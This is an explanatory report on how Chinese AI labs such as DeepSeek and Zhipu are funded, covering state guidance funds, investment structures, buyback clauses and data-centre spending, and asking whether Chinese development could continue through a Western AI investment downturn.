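# Chinese AI Labs and Whether They Could Keep Advancing Through a Western Investment Downturn

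## Who are the Chinese AI labs, and what makes one "state-backed"?

A Chinese AI lab is a company or research institute in China that builds large AI models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and other software. The labs' best-known American rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, run mostly on private money, and investors have begun to show doubts. *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell into a correction on 20 November 2026 as the AI boom showed signs of weakness. If private investors in the United States and allied countries pulled back sharply, would Chinese developers keep improving their models with help from their own government?

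In this report, a Western investment downturn means a sustained fall in private funding for AI companies and data centres in the United States and allied countries, whatever its cause. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model can lose the label within months. Compute is the processing power available to train and run models. Developers rent it or buy it through capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers learned in training. Chinese developers release many of their models this way, so those models would stay in circulation even if their makers ran out of money.

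In this report, "state-backed" means that a developer receives money, computing power, contracts or policy favours from the Chinese state, though the state does not necessarily own it or choose its research. Nearly every Chinese lab is state-backed in this sense, but the amount of support and what the state gets in return vary greatly.

### Four groups of developers

Private firms build China's leading models. *Full Stack* (2025), a survey of Chinese industrial policy by the US research organisation RAND, credits private technology firms with most of the sector's growth and treats state support as a help to an already strong industry. Among its examples of Chinese foundation models, the large general models on which other software runs, four come from start-ups, three from big technology companies and only one, Wu Dao (2021), from a public body.

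The big technology companies are Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), ByteDance (the parent of TikTok), Tencent (the operator of WeChat) and Baidu (search). Shareholders own all four. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded, while ByteDance is private. Their managers decide what to research, usually with existing products in mind. The companies develop models, such as Alibaba's Qwen family, and own much of the cloud capacity that smaller developers rent. Alibaba holds 35.8% of the Chinese market for AI cloud services, according to The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips. The big technology companies finance their own competitors as well, so Chinese AI funding doesn't come only from the state and venture funds.

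The independent start-ups are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax. Founders and outside investors own them in varying proportions, and the founders set the research agenda. In June 2026 Zhipu was worth about $95 billion on the stock market and MiniMax $17.7 billion, while private investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion and DeepSeek at about $59 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

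Besides models, the start-ups have contributed methods for getting more out of scarce chips. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, in which a model keeps a compressed version of the conversation so far and so needs less memory. DeepSeek was also an early Chinese adopter of the "mixture of experts" design, in which each problem goes to a specialised part of the model and the rest stays idle. Moonshot used both in its K2 and K3 models, and DeepSeek used a training technique that Moonshot had refined, according to an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by the Indian newspaper Mint. Because the labs publish such methods, others could keep using them if any one company failed.

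State research institutes form the third group. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in November 2018 with backing from the Beijing city government and the science ministry, and the South China Morning Post says it is known as the cradle of Chinese research on language models. Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the state-backed bodies that officials call New R&D Institutes. Governments fund these institutes and set their purpose, but the people who run them often come from industry. Zhou Bowen, who took over the Shanghai laboratory in 2024, had been a chief scientist at IBM's Watson Group and then head of AI research at the retailer JD.com. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing academy describes its task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", according to an interview summary from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, *Huang Tiejun* (2025).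 He calls the companies that have grown out of the academy a by-product.

In early 2025, analysts at MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, wrote that big companies drive AI development in the United States, whereas in China state-backed labs such as Shanghai's are frontrunners. That fairly describes basic research, the training of scientists and work on AI governance, but the strongest Chinese models of the past two years came from companies.

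The last group, Huawei and the state telecom companies, trains its own models but mainly supplies the other labs with chips, data centres and customers. Huawei makes the Ascend AI chips and the software for programming them, and runs a cloud service. It is formally a private company, and its management describes it as employee-owned, but it is closer to state policy than any of the start-ups. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-owned. In February 2025 all three built DeepSeek's models into their services, which reach over a billion users, according to Shanghai Daily's *With telecom carriers on board, DeepSeek emerges as national AI powerhouse*.

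### What the state gives, and what it can take

Share purchases are the most visible form of backing. Central and local governments mostly buy shares through guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries to attract private money. In the first half of 2026, AI received nearly half of all equity investment in China, and most of that came from government-backed funds, according to an association of state-owned investors cited in Mint.

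A shareholding is a poor guide to influence, however, because voting rights need not match the money invested. An investor can put in billions and have no say, as most of DeepSeek's backers did. Investors can also gain influence with little money. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how state entities acquired board seats at some private firms during the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies.

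Local governments also subsidise compute through vouchers that cover part of a developer's bill for computing power. According to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, one organisation can receive between 1 and 10 million yuan a year, depending on the city, and the subsidy covers on average 10% to 30% of a single purchase. The upper limit is about $1.5 million at the late-2026 exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. That could keep a university spin-off going, but it is very little for a company training frontier models. DeepSeek's latest fundraising brought in about ten thousand times that limit.

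Contracts and customers probably matter more. State investors usually bring access to state-linked buyers and some regulatory protection as well as money, and their investment signals that a company has become strategically important, as The Next Web put it. The value of such ties is hard to measure from outside. For example, the three telecom companies that adopted DeepSeek in 2025 could run its open-weight model on their own machines without necessarily paying DeepSeek. Their adoption gave DeepSeek users and official approval, but perhaps not much revenue.

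State backing through universities works more slowly. Tsinghua University in Beijing, a state institution, trained the founders of several start-ups. In 2018 the government cleared the way for researchers at state universities and institutes to found companies and sell their technology. Without that change, Zhipu could not have taken the form it did.

Finally, the state controls access to the stock market, and it has used that power both to restrain companies and to help them. Regulators halted the listing of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, at the last minute in 2020. Alibaba paid a fine of $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and officials opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. By 2026 the government was relaxing listing rules to help AI start-ups raise money. The state did not need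 to own shares to do any of this. Even a private lab with no state investor depends on official goodwill to list, operate and sell its services. A low state shareholding therefore shows only that the state has not paid for the company, and is weak evidence of whether the company could refuse an instruction.

### DeepSeek: state money without state votes

DeepSeek began as the AI research unit of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng set up with two university classmates and that uses AI to trade. Liang spun the unit out as a separate company in 2023. High-Flyer had spent trading profits on a stockpile of advanced graphics chips before US export restrictions tightened, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world's richest creator of AI models* (2026). DeepSeek therefore had compute from the start and did not need venture capital to get it.

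DeepSeek did not want outside capital either. In March 2025, two months after its low-cost R1 model briefly knocked down US share prices, Liang was turning investors away. He wanted to keep the spirit of a research project and was especially cautious about investors with links to the state, because he thought ties to Beijing would make it harder to spread DeepSeek's models abroad. Interfax's *Основатель стартапа DeepSeek отказался от прихода инвесторов в капитал компании* relays this from a Wall Street Journal report at the time. The state-owned Bank of China had meanwhile offered him a cheap loan.

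The cost of chips and the loss of staff changed Liang's position. DeepSeek decided to take outside money in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, Reuters reported. That July, Liang told investors that keeping his team together was the one interest he would not compromise on, and that the share options staff received after the first funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing them, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek梁文鋒：將長期投入AGI，商業收益最大化非現時目標* (2026).

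DeepSeek has never announced its first funding round, which closed in June 2026, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. But a public filing shows that a fund backed by Anhui Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker, paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. That implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. A source gave Jiang a figure of about 400 billion. The filing doesn't specify what kind of shares the fund bought, so the round's true valuation may lie anywhere between the two.

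The second round ran from July to October 2026. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan and raised more than twice that. Company registry records published in November don't give the total, but they list the investors and their shares, which can be used to check the total reported in the press. The investors jointly hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The press figures, 105.5 billion yuan raised at a valuation of 615.5 billion including the new money, imply 17.1%, which is close enough to trust both sources.

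| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Valuation, new money included | about 350 to 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest contributors | Liang, 20 billion; Tencent, 10 billion; CATL, 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, 10 billion each; China Mobile and Citic Securities, about 8 billion each |
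| State investors' share of the money | about 2% | about 27% |
| Liang's stake afterwards | 81.65% | 67.4% |

CATL is China's largest battery maker, and Citic Securities is a state-owned investment bank. The second round also drew phone makers, a carmaker, internet companies, chip firms and private investment funds. Nearly all the investors reporters have named are Chinese. The two rounds total about $23 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

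*Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, from the US technology news site The Information, is the source for the jump in state money from 2% to 27%. The Information had obtained details of the second round, and *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, repeated the percentages. The registry supports them. China Mobile and Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the round and China Telecom about 2.9%, so these three state-owned companies account for about 18%, before counting the insurer China Life, the chip foundry SMIC or the national AI fund.

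State investors supplied about 27% of the money in one DeepSeek funding round. That round sold 17.3% of the company, so they got a stake of a little under 5%. Over both rounds they put in roughly 19% of the cash, about 30 billion yuan, and received very few votes.

Liang controls his investors' votes through limited partnerships, in which one member, the general partner, makes the decisions and the others supply money. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, first-round investors had to put their capital into a partnership managed by Liang, where they had no votes and could not sell for five years. The partnership held the DeepSeek shares. The Information first reported the arrangement, and Reuters could not verify it in June, but registry records have since shown how it works. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), published by the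 Shanghai business outlet Yicai, traced both rounds to partnerships with the same general partner, a small consulting company of which Liang owns 99%. He therefore votes the second-round investors' 17.3% as well as his own 67.4%, which gives him more than four-fifths of the votes.

The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund, which bought its first-round shares directly and kept both its votes and its freedom to sell. It had invested about 1 billion yuan in a company worth some 350 billion, so it held about 0.3%. That may be enough to get it into meetings and let it see the accounts, but it is too little to outvote the other shareholders. Still, the special treatment suggests that Liang could not, or did not want to, offer the central government the same terms as everyone else.

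Other state investors had less leverage. Some stayed out of the second round because they would not enter the partnership structure, and the terms left almost no room for negotiation, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. A founder with more offers than he has shares to sell can dictate terms to state-owned companies. It is much less clear whether he could still do so if a downturn made private money scarce.

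For now Liang decides what DeepSeek works on. He told investors in July 2026 that it would not put major effort into video generation, 3D generation or models that simulate the physical world. He called programming agents (systems that carry out coding tasks on their own) one of the most important directions in AI, but thought it made more sense in the Chinese market to focus on general-purpose agents. Specialised agents for finance or medicine were a lower priority. After that he wants models that keep learning from experience. He asked investors to accept no more than a reasonable profit. These sound like a wealthy researcher's priorities rather than a ministry's plan, though they don't conflict with one.

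DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the second round because Nvidia's advanced chips were getting more expensive and because it wanted reserves in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble, 智东西 reported. One of the leading Chinese labs has therefore already raised money to prepare for a downturn. DeepSeek has also hired Citic Securities, a state-owned bank that is also a shareholder, to prepare a listing in Shanghai. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in Mint, expected the listing early in 2027.

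### Zhipu: a company out of a state university

Zhipu got its people and its early experience with very large models from a public university and a public institute, whereas DeepSeek got the equivalent from a hedge fund. Tang Jie, a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University, spun Zhipu out of his laboratory in 2019, a year after the government allowed such ventures. He funded it in part through a data-analytics platform he already ran, whose clients included Google and IBM. He was also a leading figure at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where he helped build Wu Dao, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters that set a record for size in 2021, according to Pandaily.

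Government investors then funded Zhipu while it was still far from profitable and private investors were more hesitant. Early in 2025 it closed three state-backed rounds within weeks, including 300 million yuan from the city of Chengdu, The Manila Times (2025) reported. Another backer, Huafa Group, a state conglomerate from the southern city of Zhuhai, invested 500 million yuan, according to The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*. Shanghai's state investors added 1 billion yuan that July, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). The money came from so many places partly because Chinese cities compete to attract AI companies.

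These three contributions add up to 1.8 billion yuan, or about $250 million at the time, and there were certainly others. By mid-2025, Tang had raised around $1.25 billion from all sources, including Chinese technology giants and the venture capitalist Neil Shen. State investors have since put perhaps sixteen times the total of those three contributions into DeepSeek. Yet Zhipu is more plausibly a product of state support, because the money reached it when it was small and needed it. DeepSeek's state investors arrived after it had become famous, and some had to accept terms they disliked.

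Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University, which still held only 3.5% of the company in August 2026, according to *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Zhipu is now accountable mostly to stock market investors. In January 2026 it became the first Chinese developer of AI models to go public, listing in Hong Kong, where foreigners can trade its shares.

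The listing gave Zhipu a way to raise money that DeepSeek still lacks, and gave its backers a way to sell their shares. Zhipu's share price has since fallen a long way, partly because pre-listing investors became free to sell. DeepSeek's first-round investors cannot sell for five years, but the restriction ends if the company lists sooner, as it plans to do.

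## How does state money reach an AI company?

Much of the state money that goes into Chinese AI start-ups passes through government guidance funds. These funds buy shares, so the state can hope to get its money back and reinvest it, which it can't do with a grant.

By the end of 2024 these funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan, about $1.1 trillion, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in August 2026. Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, drew much of her analysis from interviews with Chinese investors and start-up employees, most of whom she keeps anonymous. Commitments are promises to pay, so companies must have received less than this. The total also includes partnerships that build infrastructure. Without those, the commitments come to 6.44 trillion yuan, against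 the funds' target of 10.39 trillion.

Guidance funds multiplied after 2014. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) attributes the growth of state venture capital to a reform of the Budget Law, which governs public spending. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. Economists put the sum at more than $184 billion, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which was summarizing a New York Times report. "AI-related" covers far more than language models, and most of this money was in place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

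### From Beijing to a start-up in four steps

State money usually reaches an AI company through several layers of funds, as with the national venture capital guidance fund, which the central government launched on 26 December 2025. The government put 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) into a national fund company, which invests in three regional funds. These cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, typically run by private venture firms. The sub-funds choose start-ups and buy shares in them.

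Beijing hopes to turn 100 billion yuan into a trillion by bringing in local governments, state-owned companies, banks and private investors along the way. A science ministry official quoted in Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) gives the trillion as the fund's estimated total scale, but it is a target. The size of the regional funds is also uncertain. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) gives more than 50 billion yuan each, while Wang puts their registered capital at 30 to 47 billion each. Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds averaging at most 1 billion yuan, according to *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025). Six hundred sub-funds of that size would hold at most 600 billion yuan, so reaching a trillion would take many more of them or a lot of money invested alongside.

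The outside money may itself come from the state. The "social capital" that Chinese policy documents aim to attract means any funding from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned companies and state banks. A translator's note to the State Council's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025), the cabinet's rules for the whole system, gives this definition. State-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data in Wency Chen's *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026).

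State money often doesn't show up in a start-up's list of shareholders. In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, a study for the data company PitchBook, Tng and George (2026) counted government-linked investors in more than 140 of about 1,000 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 deals a year before 2018. The gap between 14% of deals and 90% of capital probably arises because a deal lists the private venture firm even when state funds supplied most of that firm's money.

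Other national funds have a narrower purpose or invest more directly.

| Fund | Set up | Size in yuan | What it invests in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund", phase I | 2014 | 138.7 billion | Chip makers and their suppliers |
| "Big Fund", phase II | 2019 | 204 billion | The same |
| "Big Fund", phase III | 2024 | 344 billion | The same, with more weight on AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion | AI companies, from computing power and data to applications |
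| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion from the centre | Young companies in chips, AI, biotechnology and other strategic fields |

The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, helped build up SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker NAURA. Most AI labs benefit from it indirectly, as customers for Chinese chips. Boullenois, Tian and Gormley (2024) report in *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, a Rhodium Group study, that local governments and companies supplied 64% of the money for the fund's second phase but 36% for its third, with large national banks filling the gap. They add that banks are usually less willing to take long-term risks.

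Part of the National AI Industry Investment Fund's money came from phase III, so adding the two together would count some money twice. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists the three direct investments the fund had disclosed by October 2026, all in leading model developers. The fund took a stake of about 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek, put 1.4 billion into Kling AI, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou, and joined a Moonshot round that valued that company at $35 billion. The known amounts, for DeepSeek and Kling, total 4% of the fund. Private investors were already competing to back all three companies, although Wang describes the fund as aimed at early-stage ventures.

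The venture fund's rules favour companies worth less than 500 million yuan and cap each investment at 50 million yuan, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). DeepSeek's first funding round valued it at about 700 times that threshold. The fund may help a future lab get started, but it won't pay for a frontier lab's training runs.

### Why a 20-year fund produces five-year deadlines

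Chinese officials want to supply "patient capital", meaning money whose owner can wait many years and accept that some projects will fail. The venture fund has a life of 20 years. But Wang finds that by the time such money reaches a company, investors often want their return within three to five years.

Local officials are one cause, because they change posts every three to five years and need results to show when they come up for promotion, so they favour projects that make measurable progress within that time. They also commonly require companies to put money back into the local economy (*fan tou*, or local reinvestment). A company may then open an office or factory in a place it would not have chosen, with money it could have spent on research.

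The State Council's 2025 rules support Wang's account, because they try to stop much of what she describes. They bar governments from creating funds to lure companies, encourage them to cut or drop reinvestment quotas, and tell them not to judge a fund on one project or one year. The venture fund does not require reinvestment, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). Beijing can less easily change the conditions that cities attach to their own money, and encouraging cities to lower quotas is much weaker than banning quotas.

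Fear of losses also shortens state investors' time horizons. Boullenois and colleagues write that officials tend to treat a shareholding as a loan the company should repay, because a loss on state property could look like evidence of corruption. Guangzhou's 20-billion-yuan AI fund, launched in April 2026, has to earn at least 4% a year, according to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*. That return is modest for a venture fund that finds one or two great successes, but hard to reach for a cautious fund that avoids the risky companies most likely to provide them.

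The investment contract usually turns these worries into a legal duty. Under a redemption clause, a company must buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a deadline for listing on the stock market. Wang finds the clause in more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals, while lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun say more than 90% in Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). Both say about two-thirds of these clauses also bind the founder personally. Founders who can't pay may lose their assets, their freedom to travel and their chance of starting another company, and China has no personal bankruptcy law that would clear the debt. Guidance from a Supreme People's Court judge gives investors six months to demand a buyback after a company misses its target, unless the contract says otherwise. Critics expect this to make investors claim early for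 fear of losing the right.

Investors rarely recover much cash through buyback clauses. The Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners studied hundreds of rulings and found that courts sided with investors in more than 82% of buyback disputes. Only 4.62% of the cases that reached enforcement ended in full repayment, as reported in Caixin's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). The bigger danger to a company is a run, in which one investor demands a buyback and others often follow to avoid being left with unsellable shares. The company can then collapse. State investors also demand buybacks. Shenzhen Capital Group, which the local government backs, issued at least 41 litigation notices between the start of 2023 and mid-2024, 35 of them over buybacks.

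Redemption clauses go unused in good times, but investors invoke them when listings become difficult, as they did in China's weak market, according to Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026). If a slump made it hard for AI companies to list, state funds that looked like long-term shareholders could become creditors just as those companies ran short of cash. Most start-ups lack the bargaining power that let DeepSeek set its own terms.

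### An invented investment

The company, investors and figures in this example are illustrative, though the amounts stay within the venture fund's published limits. Suppose a regional fund gets three-quarters of its money from the central government. It puts 200 million yuan into a new 1 billion yuan sub-fund managed by a private venture firm.

| Investor in the sub-fund (illustrative) | Amount |
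|---|---|
| Regional fund | 200 million yuan, of which 150 million is central money |
| Investment company owned by a city | 300 million yuan |
| Investment arm of a state bank | 250 million yuan |
| Private investors | 250 million yuan |

The city is the largest investor because the rules do not allow a regional fund to be. Of the fund's 1 billion yuan, 750 million is state money in one form or another, although on paper 150 million yuan from Beijing has helped to raise a fund nearly seven times as large.

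The sub-fund then pays 40 million yuan for a tenth of a start-up whose AI model checks factory parts for defects. About 6 million came from the central government, 24 million from other state sources and 10 million from private investors. The city attached a reinvestment quota to its contribution, so the start-up agrees to open a test centre in the city. The centre costs 8 million yuan, a fifth of the investment. The founder had wanted to spend that money on engineers and computing time.

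The contract gives the start-up five years to list on the stock market. If it doesn't list by then, it must buy back the shares for the original price plus 8% simple interest a year, a total of 56 million yuan. In the fifth year the product is selling, but regulators are approving few listings and the company has 15 million yuan in the bank. The central fund whose money started the chain still has 15 years to run, but the venture firm must repay its own investors and has only six months to claim, so it demands the money. The company can't pay in full, and the founder is liable for the remaining 41 million yuan.

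### Loans, computing power and grants

State money also reaches companies outside of funds. The largest channel by volume is bank lending, which regulators steer towards technology. Small and medium-sized technology firms owed Chinese banks 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, 21.2% more than a year earlier, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That figure covers all technology, and no published breakdown shows how much went to AI. Banks also don't necessarily lend where Beijing would like. Boullenois and colleagues found that, among listed companies, new credit went mostly to the largest borrowers, often state-owned firms, because falling interest rates had squeezed bank profits and made safe customers more attractive.

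Some banks have begun to buy shares as well, through investment subsidiaries. In September 2026 a Shenzhen state investor and the investment arm of the Bank of Communications registered a fund for AI, robotics and other hardware-heavy fields. The fund has a ten-year term, which is a long time for a bank to own part of a start-up, and a target of 2 billion yuan (姚, 2026, *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*).

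Local governments also help with computing power. Besides the vouchers that cover part of a developer's bill, Beijing's city government gives firms at one technology park free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Enikos. The central government wants to pool capacity across the country so that a lab in one province can use idle machines in another. By the end of 2025, its trial platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities and could assign 110,000 petaflops of their power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. That was about 7% of the national total for AI computing.

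Government grants have also gone mainly to large companies. Boullenois and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2023, grants to the 200 listed firms that received the most grew rapidly, while grants to nearly 3,000 others grew slowly. Some provinces are now turning grants into shareholdings. Fujian opened a second fund of this kind in September 2026, with 1 billion yuan for very young companies. This may stretch the budget further, but it also gives small companies state shareholders earlier.

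### Waste, or a way to build an industry?

Wang thinks foreigners are right both that planners waste public money while investors crowd into whatever Beijing has praised, and that the state picks an industry and builds it at great speed. She thinks the crowding is part of how the industry gets built. Too many companies enter and most of them fail, but the price war between them leaves behind cheap products, trained engineers and a few strong survivors.

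There is good evidence that local governments are crowding into AI. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 named AI as a priority in their development plans for 2026 to 2030, according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026). *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (姚, 2026) lists new state-backed funds in Beijing, Wuhan, Xiamen, Shenzhen and Changsha, among other cities, in a single week of June 2026. Under trial rules issued in January 2026, governments should avoid look-alike funds and leave room for private investors, which suggests that the 2025 rules had not solved the problem.

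The number of Chinese AI companies that have closed may overstate how much money was wasted. Financiers who warn of a bubble point to roughly 80,000 that have closed or deregistered in two years, but presumably a great many of these did little more than register a business with AI in its description. The industry ministry counted only about 6,600 AI companies in the whole country in June 2026, according to Caixin.

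The best-known example of crowding is the Hundred Model War, the rush to build large language models after ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2023 Chinese developers had at least 130 models, about 40% of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Baidu's head, Robin Li, called the rush "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". But much of that waste was private. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all took part, and an American product had set off the race. Humanoid robots are a better test of the state's own effect. The industry ministry published guidelines for them in November 2023, provinces and cities followed with plans and funds, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market.

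Some results of the Hundred Model War fit the more favourable story. The price of using Chinese models through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model, fell by more than 90%. Use of models on China's public clouds was nearly five times as high in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. But this doesn't show that state funds caused the gains, since DeepSeek took part in the same competition without outside investors.

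*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence on the funds themselves by comparing state and private venture investments in Chinese AI firms. State funds invested in more places and chose firms that looked weaker beforehand, yet those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors often followed state funds. Among AI firms that had both kinds of money, 71% had received state money first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study published by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

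This supports the idea that state funds find companies that private investors overlook, but less strongly than it first appears. A firm that has produced little software can double its output more easily than an established one. Private investors who follow the state may have learned something about the company, or they may only expect the government to look after it. The researchers leave open whether the gains justify the spending.

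The other main criticism of the system is that many data centres are underused. According to 赛格大道, China had more than 500 AI data centres operating in June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or in planning, but average utilisation was only about 30%. An official research institute put it at 36.8% for 2025. The article blames mismatched incentives. Local governments judge a project by the money invested, the number of racks and the nominal computing power, while the companies that might rent it care about the cost of an hour on a chip. One new hall in western China, with room for 100,000 Chinese AI chips, had filled less than 20% of its racks.

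At the same time, Alibaba's chief executive said that hardly a chip in its cloud was idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) explains how both can be true. Developers are short of advanced chips, while older, weaker ones sit unused because popular AI software runs badly on them and nobody matches spare capacity with customers. Much of the unused capacity is therefore in machines that a frontier lab would not want even at a low price.

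*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracked more than 1,000 facilities for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls the belief that "China is empty" a lazy assumption. Part of the disagreement arises because usage rates and vacancy rates measure different things. A low usage rate means that installed chips are often idle, while a high vacancy rate means that much of the space has no chips installed. The investment bank Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were filling new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce, according to 世界新聞網. More state money for buildings would not relieve that shortage.

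## Who pays for the data centres, and does revenue cover the cost?

Large companies pay for most of China's AI data centres, and state funds pay for a much smaller part. The fullest estimate of the cost is in Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright published in September 2026. They expect Chinese AI capex to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, up 103% in a year, and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion) in 2027. They estimate American data-centre investment at around $800 billion in 2026, nearly six times the Chinese total.

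Tian and Wright surveyed 13 firms. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Huawei and the three state telecom companies form a second group, and Zhipu and MiniMax are AI labs. The other four, GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei, build data centres and rent them out. ByteDance is not one of the 13, but the 932 billion yuan probably covers it too, because Tian and Wright name its increased budget as the biggest contributor to this year's growth.

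The 60 billion yuan national AI fund equals about 6% of what these companies plan to spend in 2026. The third phase of the Big Fund equals little more than a third of that year's spending, and it has to last for years.

The state's role is bigger than its funds suggest, because it also owns the three telecom companies and pays for much of the hardware industry. Since 2023, guidance funds and other government investors have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, mostly state-owned, another 14%, according to *荣鼎报告审视中国AI融资* (2026), a summary of the Rhodium study by the Chinese business site Huxiu. Private money dominated investment in models and applications. Chips and servers can serve as collateral for a loan, but much of a lab's value lies in what a few hundred researchers know. Private venture firms manage a lot of state money, so the private share may include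 some of it.

The credit-rating agency Moody's also published an estimate in September 2026, which Caixin Global reported. Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* includes a third estimate, by the investment manager Capital Group.

| Estimate | China, 2025 | China, 2026 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | about $68 billion (from its growth rate) | $139 billion | about $800 billion |
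| Moody's | about $65 billion | $140–165 billion | over $785 billion |
| Capital Group | $57 billion | $118 billion | $791 billion |

Rhodium and Moody's give similar figures for 2026, although they count different things. Moody's counts all capital spending by China's leading technology companies, whether or not it is for AI. Rhodium counts only AI infrastructure but includes telecom companies, labs and data-centre operators. These differences seem to roughly cancel out. The two disagree more about 2027, when Moody's expects spending to stay between $140 billion and $165 billion. Such forecasts go out of date quickly. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest just over $70 billion in AI in 2026.

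### Where the spare cash went

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. While it is positive, a company can build data centres without borrowing, selling shares or running down its savings. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. The 2026 figure is about 100 billion yuan below the 2025 half-year average of 85 billion yuan.

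Capex doesn't show the whole cost. In the second quarter of 2026 Tencent paid about 51 billion yuan in advance for AI-related purchases, nearly as much as its capex for the quarter. Such prepayments reduce operating cash flow, and therefore free cash flow, before the equipment arrives.

The same thing has happened in the United States. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in all of 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, about 85% below the 2025 pace.

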